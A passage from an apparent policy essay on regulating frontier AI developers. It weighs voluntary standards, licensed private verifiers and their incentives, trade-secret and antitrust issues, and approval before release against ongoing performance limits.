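Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would rely mainly on voluntary standards from private technical bodies, like those that develop internet standards, because these bodies draw on people who know the technology, competing standards can coexist, and the results apply across borders. They admit that such standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the process. But they argue that voluntary standards should be compared with actual regulation, which is slow and short of expertise.

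A voluntary standard can't serve as a limit unless a law adopts it. Legislators and agencies often adopt such standards. Clark and Hadfield cite a California rule that requires car air-conditioning shops to own equipment that meets a Society of Automotive Engineers standard. But federal agencies can adopt only a specific edition of a standard. If the technical body revises it, the agency needs another rulemaking to adopt the new edition, which loses much of the benefit of the technical body's speed.

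Companies could also capture a standards body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a case in which steel companies had packed a standards association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one company's employees could have a lot of influence on a committee. Technical bodies are best suited to deciding how to run and score a test, but a government that answers to voters should choose the limit.

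### Private verifiers

Clark and Hadfield propose private regulators that would each need a government license. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. A private regulator could then analyze data from the vehicles, spot dangerous behavior and require changes. The government would revoke the regulator's license if its clients' accident rate was too high. Clark and Hadfield hope this system would attract engineers and investment that public agencies can't.

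Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that met a licensed body's standards and passed a yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo verification but let each choose its own verifier.

One objection is that verifiers will compete on leniency. King expects reputation to prevent this, since no developer would want a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer that wants a quick, cheap and painless review may prefer an easy verifier. Clark and Hadfield themselves discuss, as a warning, the credit-rating agencies that bond issuers paid to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis.

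Supporters of private regulators argue that these regulators wouldn't compete on quality, because each would have to achieve the government's required outcome to keep its license. Rivals would also have a reason to expose a regulator that cheated. This works for car accidents, which are common enough to count, but works badly for catastrophes, because a careless regulator could go ten years without one. The argument would be much stronger if the government set a numeric limit on safeguard failures and retested a sample of each regulator's clients itself. Blind examinations with planted flaws would also help.

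Ball replies instead that the government would revoke the license of a verifier that ignores violations, and all of its clients would lose their legal protection. Developers would avoid a verifier whose other clients might put its license at risk. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt for this industry. If five developers used two verifiers, at least three would share one, and officials might hesitate to strip protection from most of the industry at once.

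The small number of frontier developers weakens other safeguards as well. Clark and Hadfield warn that two or three developers may be too few to support competing regulators. They also expect governments to save effort by supervising perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but most of that saving disappears because there are far fewer than 1,000 frontier developers. ARI would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that any one developer can provide. A 15 percent cap would require each verifier to have at least seven clients, which may be more than the market contains.

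ARI's other proposals are more promising. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and verifiers would rotate. Government teams would do all the examining at first, because no healthy market of verifiers exists. Later, each developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk, and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. Assignment is the best of these protections, because verifiers can't win work by being lenient if developers don't choose them. Officials would still decide whether the standards were adequate.

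### Secrets, patents and rivals

To set a limit, the regulator needs the best performer's data, which that company may regard as trade secrets. Under the Clean Water Act, a plant can keep its processes confidential, but data about its discharge are public. An AI law could likewise make public how often each safeguard failed while letting the company keep the design secret. This would also avoid showing attackers how to get past the safeguard.

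Averaging won't hide a company's results in a small industry. EPA's selenium limit came from two plants with a combined average of 7.528 µg/L. An operator who knew that its own plant averaged 7.134 could double the combined figure, subtract 7.134 and find that the other plant averaged about 7.92. An average across five AI developers would hide slightly more, but four of them could still pool their results to calculate the fifth's. Publishing each developer's failure rate is simpler, and a developer that wants to challenge the limit in court needs to see those rates anyway.

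Even if the law lets firms use any method, they may have to license a competitor's technology if only one patented filter can meet the limit. Under the Clean Air Act, if a company needs a patent to meet certain emission standards and has no reasonable alternative, a court can order the owner to license it on reasonable terms. An AI statute could copy that provision, though it wouldn't help with unpatented know-how. The regulator could also wait to enforce a limit until at least two independent methods can meet it. That would delay some improvements, but it would preserve the choice of methods that justifies a performance standard.

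Ball notes that companies could save effort by sharing safety research, but that sharing it directly may break antitrust law, so a government or private intermediary would have to handle the exchange. Antitrust risk is also a reason to have an agency set the limit. US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule. Companies take a greater risk if they agree on limits among themselves, such as the limits on capability that OpenAI proposed, because courts are suspicious of rivals who agree to restrict what they sell. An agency can reduce the risk further by collecting data from each developer separately instead of asking an industry committee for a number.

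### Approval before release

A regulator could also require approval before a company releases a model, as the FDA does for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto over what the company does next. The two parts reinforce each other because a company that needs permission has a reason to test more than it otherwise would and to use the regulator's methods. The company also has a reason to behave well, since its future profits depend on approval of its next products.

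Developers and their customers keep modifying AI models, so a regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs approval. A veto over release could come too late, because an unreleased model, unlike a shelved drug, can still do harm. Tests before release also miss risks that nobody thinks to test for. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of financial stress tests that, before 2008, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

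A discharge permit works differently because its limit applies every day, although a plant does need the permit before it starts discharging. An AI developer with a similar permit could update its model without seeking approval each time, as long as the model kept meeting the limit in random tests. This fits hosted models well, because the developer can fix or withdraw them. Ball's preference for regulating the company instead of each model is consistent with this approach.

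A release should require the regulator's prior approval where a mistake would be irreversible, as with published weights or a model that could give substantial help with a biological weapon. For ordinary updates to hosted models, a binding limit that applies during operation is enough and would spare the regulator hundreds of decisions.

The regulator would have to keep checking models after approving them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to.
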